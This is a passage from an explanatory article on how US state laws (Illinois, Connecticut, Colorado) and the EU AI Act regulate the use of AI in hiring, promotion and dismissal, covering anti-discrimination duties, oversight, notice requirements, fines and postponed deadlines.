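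Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or dismissal, even if they don't intend to discriminate. It also forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

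Colorado went furthest, passing a law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. After companies complained about the cost, the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and the state then moved to replace it with a narrower one from January 2027. The replacement relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of a general duty to prevent discrimination. An applicant might learn why a program rejected her, but the developer would have less reason to check beforehand for a gap in outcomes between women and men. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

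### The AI Act's hiring duties

The EU's AI Act places more of the duties on suppliers. It classifies as high-risk most software that targets job advertisements, filters applications, evaluates candidates, or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. A supplier must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce them, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Suppliers of hiring software normally certify their own compliance, without the outside auditor that New York requires.

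An employer must assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform its workers and the applicants the system helps assess. A person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects her. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. A ban on most software that claims to read people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025. Until the postponed duties apply, a rejected applicant in Europe still has data protection rights over automated decisions. She can also use equal treatment law and its shifted burden of proof, as the complainants did in the Dutch and French cases about Facebook's job advertisements.
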